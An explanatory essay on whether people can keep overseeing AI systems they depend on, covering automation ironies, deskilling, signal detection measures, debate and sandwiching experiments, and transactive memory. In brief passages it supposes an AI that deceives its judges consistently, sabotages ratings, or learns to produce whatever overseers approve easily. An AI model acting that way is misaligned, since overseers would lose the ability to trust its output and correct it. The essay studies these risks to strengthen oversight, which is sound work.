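# Can Humans Oversee AI Systems They Have Learned to Depend On?

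## What does checking an AI system's work demand of a person?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. An overseer might be an engineer who reads code before it enters a product, a radiologist who confirms or rejects what software has marked on a scan, or a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers. Regulators rely on overseers as much as developers do. The European Union's AI Act calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems in Article 14 and AI literacy in Article 4. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, both provisions largely assume a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. That empirical assumption may be false.

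AI systems depend on human judgement at three stages. During training, raters typically see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the main model so that its answers score well. The main model therefore learns from the raters' mistakes too. If they regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, it becomes more confident and less accurate. Before release, people write test questions, decide the right answers and read transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour. After release, they read logs, approve or refuse actions, and review finished work before anyone uses it. Automated graders now do much of this, but people still decide what the graders should look for and whether to trust them.

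Checking an AI system's work becomes harder when the work is beyond the abilities of the person judging it. Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well alone, usually with another AI's help. For example, one model might point out flaws in another's answer, or two models might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

### How much work has moved from doing to checking

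The shift from doing work to directing and reviewing it is easiest to see in software. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Drawing on that filing, Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an earlier count of merged code, in which Claude's share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026.

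The volume of code has also grown, with the average engineer contributing more than 45 times as much per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As a rough illustration, suppose that in 2024 an engineer needed one hour to review a day's worth of one engineer's code. Someone who now reviews for eight hours has eight times as long to read 45 times as much code, so each line gets less than a fifth of the attention it used to get. What the multiple measures is uncertain. As Montoro points out, the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or include a figure for how much of the generated code reaches production without human changes. Anthropic itself calls lines of code an imperfect measure, one of quantity over quality. Still, the company predicted that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not read as fast as Claude writes, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude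 writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened.

Anthropic has responded partly with more automation, and a Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, bugs that very good engineers had missed. The automatic reviewer is therefore useful, but someone still has to notice the bugs it misses.

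Research is moving in the same direction. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for September. Yet in its amended prospectus, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Understanding is the more demanding requirement, because a company cannot produce it simply by assigning someone to supervise.

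### The parts of the job

An engineer might review an AI-written change to how an online shop issues refunds. The code runs and passes its tests, but it converts refunds for foreign-currency purchases at the exchange rate on the day of the refund. The shop's policy is to use the rate on the day of sale.

To catch this, she needs enough subject knowledge to know the policy and to know that exchange rates can cause errors in refunds. She also needs the separate ability to find the error. Many people who could write the refund code correctly would miss the mistake in four hundred lines of someone else's code, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

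A reviewer cannot read every line with equal care, so she has to know when to look harder. Reviewers look for cues such as code that handles money, an unfamiliar library, or an explanation that does not quite match the change. Polished writing is a poor guide to whether a language model is right, because its wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, notes that novices often mistake this fluency for reliability.

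The engineer then has to judge her own reliability. Psychologists call a person's judgement of their own knowledge, performance and thinking metacognition, and they call the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right calibration. Tsim and colleagues follow the psychologist John Flavell in dividing metacognition into knowledge (what I believe about my abilities and the task), monitoring (how well I think it is going) and control (what I do about it). An engineer who overrates her grasp of currency rules sees no reason to call a colleague from finance. Such overrating is common among beginners. Cleary and colleagues (2019), cited by Tsim and colleagues, studied 157 first-year medical students who took histories from virtual patients and examined them. Between 95% and 98% of the students overestimated their own performance. Garbayo and colleagues (2023) ran simulations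 with 80 student teams. Faculty rated the teams' diagnostic accuracy at 23% to 74%, while the students' own confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Discussion within the team narrowed the gap but did not close it. These were novices, so the figures do not carry over directly to a senior engineer, but they suggest that self-report is a bad way to find out whether an overseer is competent.

The last requirement is persistence. The reviewer should check the forty-first change of the day as carefully as the first, and take more care with a change that is hard to understand, even though approving it is the easiest way to be rid of it.

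A person can meet one of these demands and not another. A retired expert may know the subject well but lack the patience to check carefully, and a diligent junior employee may read every line without knowing the policy. An experiment on memory or confidence therefore bears on only one part of the overseer's job and doesn't by itself show how many errors an overseer would miss.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

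Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated these systems because they thought human operators were unreliable, yet they left them the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators were left with monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

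Taking over from an automated system is the more obvious difficulty. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills, particularly fine timing, deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Mental skills also depend on use. People retrieve knowledge from long-term memory more efficiently the more often they use it, and they build this kind of working knowledge only through practice and feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching alone isn't enough. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, often something unusual, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. Automation removes the practice that would prepare them for these rare, hard cases. AI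 researchers have since named their version of this problem the "paradox of supervision".

Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies, going back to Mackworth's in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers may make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. They can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge thought the monitor's job was impossible when engineers had brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

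Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and Bainbridge wrote that those plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A company whose senior engineers learned to program before 2023 is in a similar position, and its present record of catching errors may be a poor guide to its record in ten years.

Bainbridge offered several remedies. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Automatic systems should fail obviously, and where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a pace the people can follow, even if that is less efficient. She warned against deliberately making the computer fail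 more often to keep the operator awake, because the operator would then stop trusting it. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

It is unclear how far her argument applies to AI oversight. Her paper draws on earlier studies and does not measure how fast skill decays. Her operators also had only seconds or minutes to respond, while a code reviewer can take the afternoon. She conceded that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers", so AI oversight has a real advantage as long as employers leave reviewers the time. At 45 times the code per engineer, a backlog could put reviewers under the kind of time pressure that control room operators faced, and a good part of that advantage could disappear.

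### Four ways for an overseer to fail

Suppose the engineer approves the faulty refund code. There are at least four explanations.

She may have known the policy and still let the error through because the AI reviewer had not flagged it. This is automation bias, which means following a tool's wrong advice or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors of this kind around 55% of the time, although the information they needed was available. It names none of the studies, so the figure is only a rough indication. A reviewer with automation bias still has the ability to check the work, so she may well find the mistake if she sees the same code without the tool's verdict.

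Or she may have lost track of the current situation. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Their mental picture of the plant, made up of predictions and past decisions, took time to build. An engineer whose agents rewrote the payment system last week has no such picture, however able she is, though an hour or two of reading might give her one. One Anthropic employee, in *When AI builds itself*, said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

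Deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, takes longer to repair. The engineer could have found the error three years ago, but today she cannot, even with plenty of time and no tool in front of her. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a possible medical case in which endoscopists used to AI assistance found precancerous lesions at a rate of 22.4% without it, down from 28.4% before they began using it.

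In never-skilling, a person never acquires the skill. The engineer joined the company after the AI had taken over the refund code and all code like it, so she never did the work that taught earlier engineers where such code goes wrong. Because her performance does not decline, researchers cannot detect the problem by comparing her with her own past and have to compare her with people who learned the job without the tool. Tsim and colleagues add a related case, mis-skilling, in which the learner picks up a flawed version of the skill and believes it is correct.

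The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Hiding the tool's verdict until the reviewer has formed her own view might reduce automation bias, but it wouldn't help someone who never learned the policy. The distinctions also help prevent a common misreading. If researchers take away an assistant and performance drops immediately, they have measured unaided performance but have not yet shown deskilling. The participants may be missing context, working in an unfamiliar way, or may never have been any better without the assistant. To show a loss of skill, the researchers need an earlier record of the same people's unaided performance or a good comparison group.

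### Telling a worse checker from a more lenient one

Any of these failures can show up in the data as uncaught errors. Measuring how well a checker performs requires both the detection rate, which is the share of real errors the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct items the checker wrongly flags. The detection rate is nearly useless on its own because a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%.

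Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s out of work on radar, combines the two. The theory treats each item as producing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items produce more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever rises above a threshold of her choosing. Two things can therefore change. The ranges can move closer together, so that errors and correct work look more alike to her, or she can shift the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures the distance between the ranges:

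d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct work has z values of 0.84 and −1.28, so her d′ is about 2.12. A d′ of zero would mean she flags errors and correct work at the same rate.

Now let her detection rate fall to 60%. If her false alarms stay at 10%, d′ drops to about 1.53 and she has become worse at telling errors from correct work. If her false alarms fall as well, to about 3%, d′ is still 2.12. She sees the difference as well as ever and has become readier to accept. With 1,000 items to check, of which 50 contain an error, the counts look like this:

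| Reviewer | Errors flagged (of 50) | Correct items flagged (of 950) | d′ | Items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 95 | 2.12 | 89.5% |
| Worse at telling them apart | 30 | 95 | 1.53 | 88.5% |
| Readier to accept | 30 | 29 | 2.12 | 95.1% |

The last column, plain accuracy, is misleading. The reviewer who is readier to accept the AI's work has the highest accuracy, although she misses twice as many errors as she did at the start. When errors are rare, accuracy depends mostly on approving correct work, so someone who approved everything unread would score 95%.

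Much of the evidence on AI and human skill reports only a single rate, such as the share of errors caught. A drop in that rate can mean that reviewers have become more lenient or that they have become less able to see errors. A lenient reviewer may respond the same day to a warning or a higher penalty for missed errors. A reviewer who can no longer see the errors needs practice or a better tool, because a warning will only make her flag more of everything. A rise in detection can be ambiguous too. If a training course moves reviewers from 60% detection and 3% false alarms to 80% and 10%, it has made them more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct work. In the example, they catch ten more errors and raise 66 more false alarms, which may be worthwhile when a missed error would do serious harm.

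d′ has its own weaknesses. The simple formula assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for faulty and correct items. Many experiments also plant only a handful of errors. With ten of them, the difference between 80% and 60% is two errors, which luck can easily produce. And when researchers give participants only faulty items, there are no false alarms to count and no d′ to compute. The share of faulty items matters as well. In a laboratory half of them may be wrong, and participants soon learn to be suspicious. At work it may be one in fifty, or one in a thousand, and after a long run of good output people stop looking, as Bainbridge's operators did.

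## Do AI-assisted oversight methods still depend on human skill?

Scalable oversight methods give part of the checking to an AI. The main methods are AI critique, debate between AIs, breaking a task into parts, and AI raters. Each still leaves a person with a judgement to make, so it matters whether overseers lose their skill. The skill needed differs between methods.

### What each method leaves to the person

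A person using AI critique has to tell real faults from invented ones and look for faults the critic missed. If the critic complains about variable names in the refund code but overlooks the exchange rate, the engineer still has to know the shop's policy to catch the omission, and a long list of complaints may persuade her that the check was thorough. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarizes results showing that CriticGPT, a critic model from 2024, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

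The same researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested which kind of AI help makes people better at checking facts. People from an online recruitment pool judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker had low confidence, unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. When they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations and weighed that evidence themselves, they were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict brought no reliable gain, because people then did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong.

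Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly. The judge doesn't need to know the answer beforehand, but does need to follow both arguments, notice when one side avoids a point, and give up a belief when the arguments against it are stronger.

Breaking a task into parts replaces a question that is too hard to judge with smaller ones that a person can judge. Someone still has to check each part and confirm that together they answer the original question, so the method helps only if it makes each check easier. The reviewer from the previous section flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct work. If she checks a job in twenty parts, one of them faulty, and the parts are no easier for her to judge than whole jobs were, she still has a one-in-five chance of missing the fault and will also flag about two sound parts.

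Some mathematical work on oversight rules out this problem by defining the correct answer as whatever the human judges it to be. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead models a person who carries out the checks and can get them wrong. Its guarantees therefore depend on two error rates that must be supplied for each application: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If people get worse at checking, the second rate rises and the guarantees weaken.

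With AI raters, a model grades the work and people audit the grades. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. That gives a d′ of about 1.13, roughly half that of the reviewer above. The experts also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often where the AI was wrong (21%) than where it was right (17%).

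### The sandwiching experiment

Such methods are difficult to test on systems that exceed all human experts, because nobody can grade the results. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, as everyone would have to with a model more capable than any expert. Experts grade the results at the end.

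In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first simple version of this at Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test built on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story. The researchers used an existing answer key in place of the experts.

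| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant and their own unaided scores, an encouraging result for the field. But the figures come from only eight people, because Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per task who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%). Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Someone overseeing a more capable system does not get that feedback.

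The participants' confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims that sounded plausible, and concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

### Where the gains came from

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the transcripts and looked at how the successful participants had used the assistant. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and a replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This is the opposite of what we might expect if careful cross-examination explained the gains. The researchers suggest that participants often just answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went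 with the model.

A made-up example shows how far that rule can go. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, scoring about 55. Suppose also that the model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, they score 40 + 39 = 79. This is close to the real result, but the person has not evaluated any of the model's answers. If the model then improves until it also knows those 40 answers, the person adds nothing to the score and has had no practice in telling when the model is wrong.

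The transcripts do not prove that this happened, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard and would get more of those wrong under any strategy. The explanation also fails for QuALITY, where participants could not have known the story in advance and the length of the conversation made no difference. Those participants seem to have used the model to find passages and then read the passages themselves, which is a more promising kind of checking. For MMLU, the reanalysis does not show how much of the gain, if any, came from evaluating the assistant.

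Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions that participants probably could not answer. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after questioning a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers. Accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the 75% the model achieved alone. People who saw both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, too small a difference to count as a benefit overall. In an exploratory analysis, seeing both arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong.

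In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model itself had switched to the right answer. In 40 others, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. This is real checking skill, but it depends on the model being inconsistent. A consistently wrong or competently deceptive model would give people little to catch.

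In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to test its answer. This modest form of breaking a check into parts didn't help. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Subject experts later examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the items were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

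Participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. When participants found nothing against the answer, they took that as evidence for it. The conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes a participant who could not follow the legal material and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". That was a reasonable choice, since the model was right 75% of the time. Someone who had agreed with it every time, without doing any research, would have done at least as well as the average participant.

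Another ten people answered the questions with web search alone, without seeing the AI's answer. They averaged 73%, the same as the 106 people who had seen it, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The larger group's scores clustered tightly around the model's own accuracy. Seeing the answer first may have raised the scores of people who were weak at research and lowered the scores of those who were strong at it. However, the group of ten was tiny, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

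These results come from simple methods, older models and lay judges, and Recchia and colleagues say they reveal little about scalable oversight in general. The results do suggest that any scalable oversight method should have to produce better judgments than simply agreeing with the model.

### People judging debates

Debate has done better with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate experiment, the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from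 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one side instead, accuracy showed no real change (51.3% to 48.8%).

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single adviser. With the single adviser, accuracy fell most among judges who started with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%. Hearing two opposing advocates seems to protect judges from being persuaded by one who is wrong.

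The single adviser is a weak baseline, however, because in experiments like these it typically argues for the wrong answer half the time. A good model that chose its own side would be right far more often, so people could do well by simply agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people using a scalable oversight method had outperformed people who simply heard a leading model's own answer. In Carro and colleagues' study, five commercial AI models answered the debate questions correctly 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, while the human judges reached 58% after reading one.

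Those figures would justify dismissing the human judge only if accuracy were all that mattered. Agreeing with the model works only as long as the model is trying to give the right answer, and oversight exists partly to find out whether it is. Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI isn't safe either. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

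The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger. A loss of human skill would presumably do the same kind of damage, since it would also widen the gap.

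### Can many weak judges replace a few good ones?

An organisation with mediocre judges could ask more of them and take a vote. Suppose eleven people judge an answer independently, each with probability p of being right. The majority is right when at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 37% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. With 101 judges, the first group would reach about 98% and the second would fall to about 16%. A majority vote amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong, so it cannot correct for judges who are worse than chance, and a persuasive wrong argument could put them in that position.

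The formula also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose the eleven learned the subject from the same assistant and share one of its misconceptions, which affects a quarter of the questions. Each judge is right 30% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest. That is still 60% overall, but the majority is right only 71% of the time. Adding judges cannot raise this above 75%, because a large group will be wrong on almost every question that the misconception affects.

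Real votes show losses of this kind. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and majorities of about five or six raters were right 80.6% of the time. Five equally accurate raters would have reached about 90% if their errors were independent, so people must often have been wrong about the same sentences. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, small groups voted correctly 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Individuals averaged 61.3% after the debate, so nearly all of the improvement came from the debate rather than from voting. Weighting votes by confidence raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3%, but letting the judges talk to each other made no difference.

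### The argument that dependence undermines oversight

If every method needs a competent person somewhere, it matters whether working with AI keeps people competent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that at present it does the opposite. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their case has roughly five steps:

1. Reliable oversight takes knowledge of the work, an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing, and deliberate critical attention.
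2. People keep these abilities by using them.
3. AI agents take away most of the occasions for using them and leave the person approving one step after another.
4. People who oversee agents for long enough therefore become worse at it.
5. Tired or detached overseers approve more bad work. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, the system learns to produce whatever gets approved easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.

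The experiments above support the first step. The second is Bainbridge's old point about plant operators. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a study of the company's own staff, provides some figures for the third. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of actions that the company's coding agent took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

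The argument depends most on its fourth step, for which the evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts, studies of people relying too much on AI answers, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The studies of over-reliance may show automation bias rather than lost skill, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches. Much of this evidence also concerns people who use AI to do a task, but reviewing is itself a task that people may get better at. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of fact-checkers after several rounds of work, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the AI's search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Reviewers may lose skill mainly when they stop actually checking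 the AI's work.

Nobody has yet shown the mechanism in the fifth step at work in a deployed system, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop. It is plausible because a reward model trained on careless approvals will predict careless approvals. It would also be hard to notice from inside the loop, since approval rates would look excellent.

The phrase "paradox of supervision" comes from Anthropic's study of its own staff, where it refers to the coding skills needed to supervise Claude. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so most were still checking a good deal. One engineer called a proposal from Claude "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior might suggest, with a problem only someone experienced would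 have seen. Another worried less about losing the ability to write code than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Some deliberately solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills.

The study did not measure anyone's skill. Its answers were not anonymous, the respondents worked for the company that makes the product, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. It does show that engineers close to the technology take the problem seriously and disagree about it.

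### Could organisations do without the skill?

Several of the engineers at Anthropic thought the worry overblown. One admitted to losing skills but said that they "could come back if they ever needed to". This is reasonable for someone who learned to program without AI, and the fact-checkers' improvement suggests that practice can raise checking ability. But relearning takes time, and the need for it may become obvious only after a serious error has got through. It also requires someone who can recognise that the skill has gone and who knows what good work looks like. Nor does it address never-skilling, where people never acquired the skill in the first place.

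A second reply is that work is moving to a higher level of abstraction, as it has before. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand. Most no longer do or know how, and few people think software is worse supervised as a result. The comparison holds for some skills, since the engineer could probably forget much of a programming language's syntax and still catch the refund error. It is less convincing as a reason to stop reading code. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, follows a published definition of the language, and engineers have tested it against that definition for years. Instructions in English have no such definition, so the model has to fill in what the writer left out, and its mistakes end up in code the engineer no longer reads.

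AI raters present the most serious challenge to the idea that oversight still depends on human skill. The AI fact-checker built by Jain and colleagues was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the majority vote of the human raters and much more often than individual raters. Accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points, to 91.3%, in the best arrangement, where people judged only the 15% or so of sentences on which the AI had low confidence and could see its search results and quotations. As AI raters improve, the share of sentences that people judge may shrink to very little.

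Even so, the researchers could calculate these percentages only because skilled human raters had already established which sentences were accurate. An organisation that replaces its raters with a model still has to check how good the model is, and check again after each update. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues say that training on human preferences can support oversight only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure. A second AI can do some of the auditing, but two models with similar training may share mistakes, as the eleven judges did. A model might also sabotage the ratings. AI raters can greatly reduce the number of skilled people an organisation needs, but those who remain have to judge harder cases with less everyday practice.

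A commenter on a forum post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues about this research argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI good enough at predicting such systems could predict the committee's verdict. If the prediction was accurate, the committee would not need to meet. The researchers replied that someone would first have to establish that it was accurate, which takes human input. They accepted that people could do much less after that, but said people would have to keep checking because values change and the system might drift. The two sides still disagree about how much human judgement is enough, but both positions require some at the start.

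Machine-checked proofs most clearly reduce the need for people who can check work line by line. In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes a mathematical claim and its proof in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program checks that every step follows. The check works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and even if the author was tired or dishonest. Engineers can do the same for some software by formally stating what a program must do and proving that it does it.

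Someone must still judge whether the proof is of the right statement. Suppose the shop demands a proof that its refund code is correct, and the formal statement is that each refund equals the foreign price converted at the rate on the day of the refund. The faulty code satisfies this statement, so the checker accepts the proof even though customers get the wrong amount. A statement can also be empty. If it covers only refunds issued before the item was sold, no refund qualifies and any program will pass.

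A ten-line statement is far easier to read than a thousand-line proof, so people do have less work to do. But they still need to know the subject well enough to notice when a precise, true statement is not the one that needed proving, and they may learn less about the subject if they no longer work through the cases themselves. Much of what overseers judge also has no formal statement to prove, such as whether a medical summary omits something that matters to the patient, or whether an agent explains its own behaviour honestly.

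## What do people remember when a tool or partner remembers for them?

A reviewer who no longer works through refund cases can still look up the refund policy. Whether that is good enough depends on what she remembers herself when something else holds the information. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for using an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing a shopping list or asking a chatbot for the main points of a contract. Most experiments on offloading use word lists, trivia and pictures, which are very different from code review, but a few test whether people notice that a record is wrong, which is close to an overseer's job.

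### Memory shared between two people

In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people who live or work together come to share a memory system, which he called transactive memory. Each person remembers some of the information and who holds the rest. In a couple, for example, one partner might remember the route to the holiday house and the other when the bills are due. Wegner later compared this system to a computer network and named three things a group has to do well: learn who knows what, pass new information to the right member, and plan how to find it again.

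*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) describes each partner as keeping a rough directory of what the other knows. With a stranger, the directory contains little more than stereotypes. It improves as partners agree on who is responsible for what, discover each other's strengths, and notice who heard about something first.

They tested the idea on 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people stayed with their partner, and others worked with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as food, history and television, and expected a joint memory test. The experimenters told some pairs which member should remember which subjects. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, each person wrote down alone what they remembered. The table shows the average number of items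 that at least one member of the pair recalled.

| Pair | No subjects assigned | Subjects assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

The evidence for the couples' advantage over strangers in the first column is weak. The difference is statistically significant only with a one-sided test, and the paper gives a second, slightly different set of averages for the strangers. The second column shows a much clearer effect: couples who received a plan recalled about a quarter less than couples who did not, perhaps because the plan interfered with an arrangement they already had. But the experiment doesn't show that couples used such an arrangement, since they divided the list no more neatly than strangers did.

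An engineer who works with an AI reviewer has a similar arrangement. She needs to know which checks it performs and to have some reason to believe it performs them well. If she assumes it checks currency conversions but nobody has set it up to do so, the conversions go unchecked. Wegner and colleagues expected the same kind of lapse when couples change who is responsible for what, with each partner leaving an item to the other.

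Her directory is also harder to keep accurate for a chatbot than for a colleague. A colleague who knows nothing about tax will usually admit it, but a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in much the same tone. An update can also suddenly change what the chatbot is good at.

### Recalling less of what a computer has saved

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner asked whether computers had become memory partners too. Their four experiments are the best-known evidence for what people now call the Google effect, though some provide much stronger evidence than others.

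In the first experiment, 69 people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. People name the colour more slowly when the word catches their attention. After hard questions, they took 712 milliseconds on average for computer-related words and 591 for other words. The researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers. Camerer and colleagues (2018) did not find this effect when they repeated the experiment as one of 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science.

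That failure doesn't affect the other three experiments, because they measured memory directly. In the second, 60 people read 40 trivia statements and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased later recalled about 30% of the statements, compared with about 20% for those who expected it to be saved. Telling people to try to remember the statements made no difference in either group.

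The third experiment more closely resembles checking. People typed 30 statements and were told after each one that the computer had erased it, saved it, or saved it to a named folder. They then read all the statements again, half of them with a changed name or date, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read before. They were right 93% of the time for erased statements, 88% for saved ones, and 85% for those saved to a named folder. They therefore made roughly twice as many mistakes on the statements in named folders as on the erased ones.

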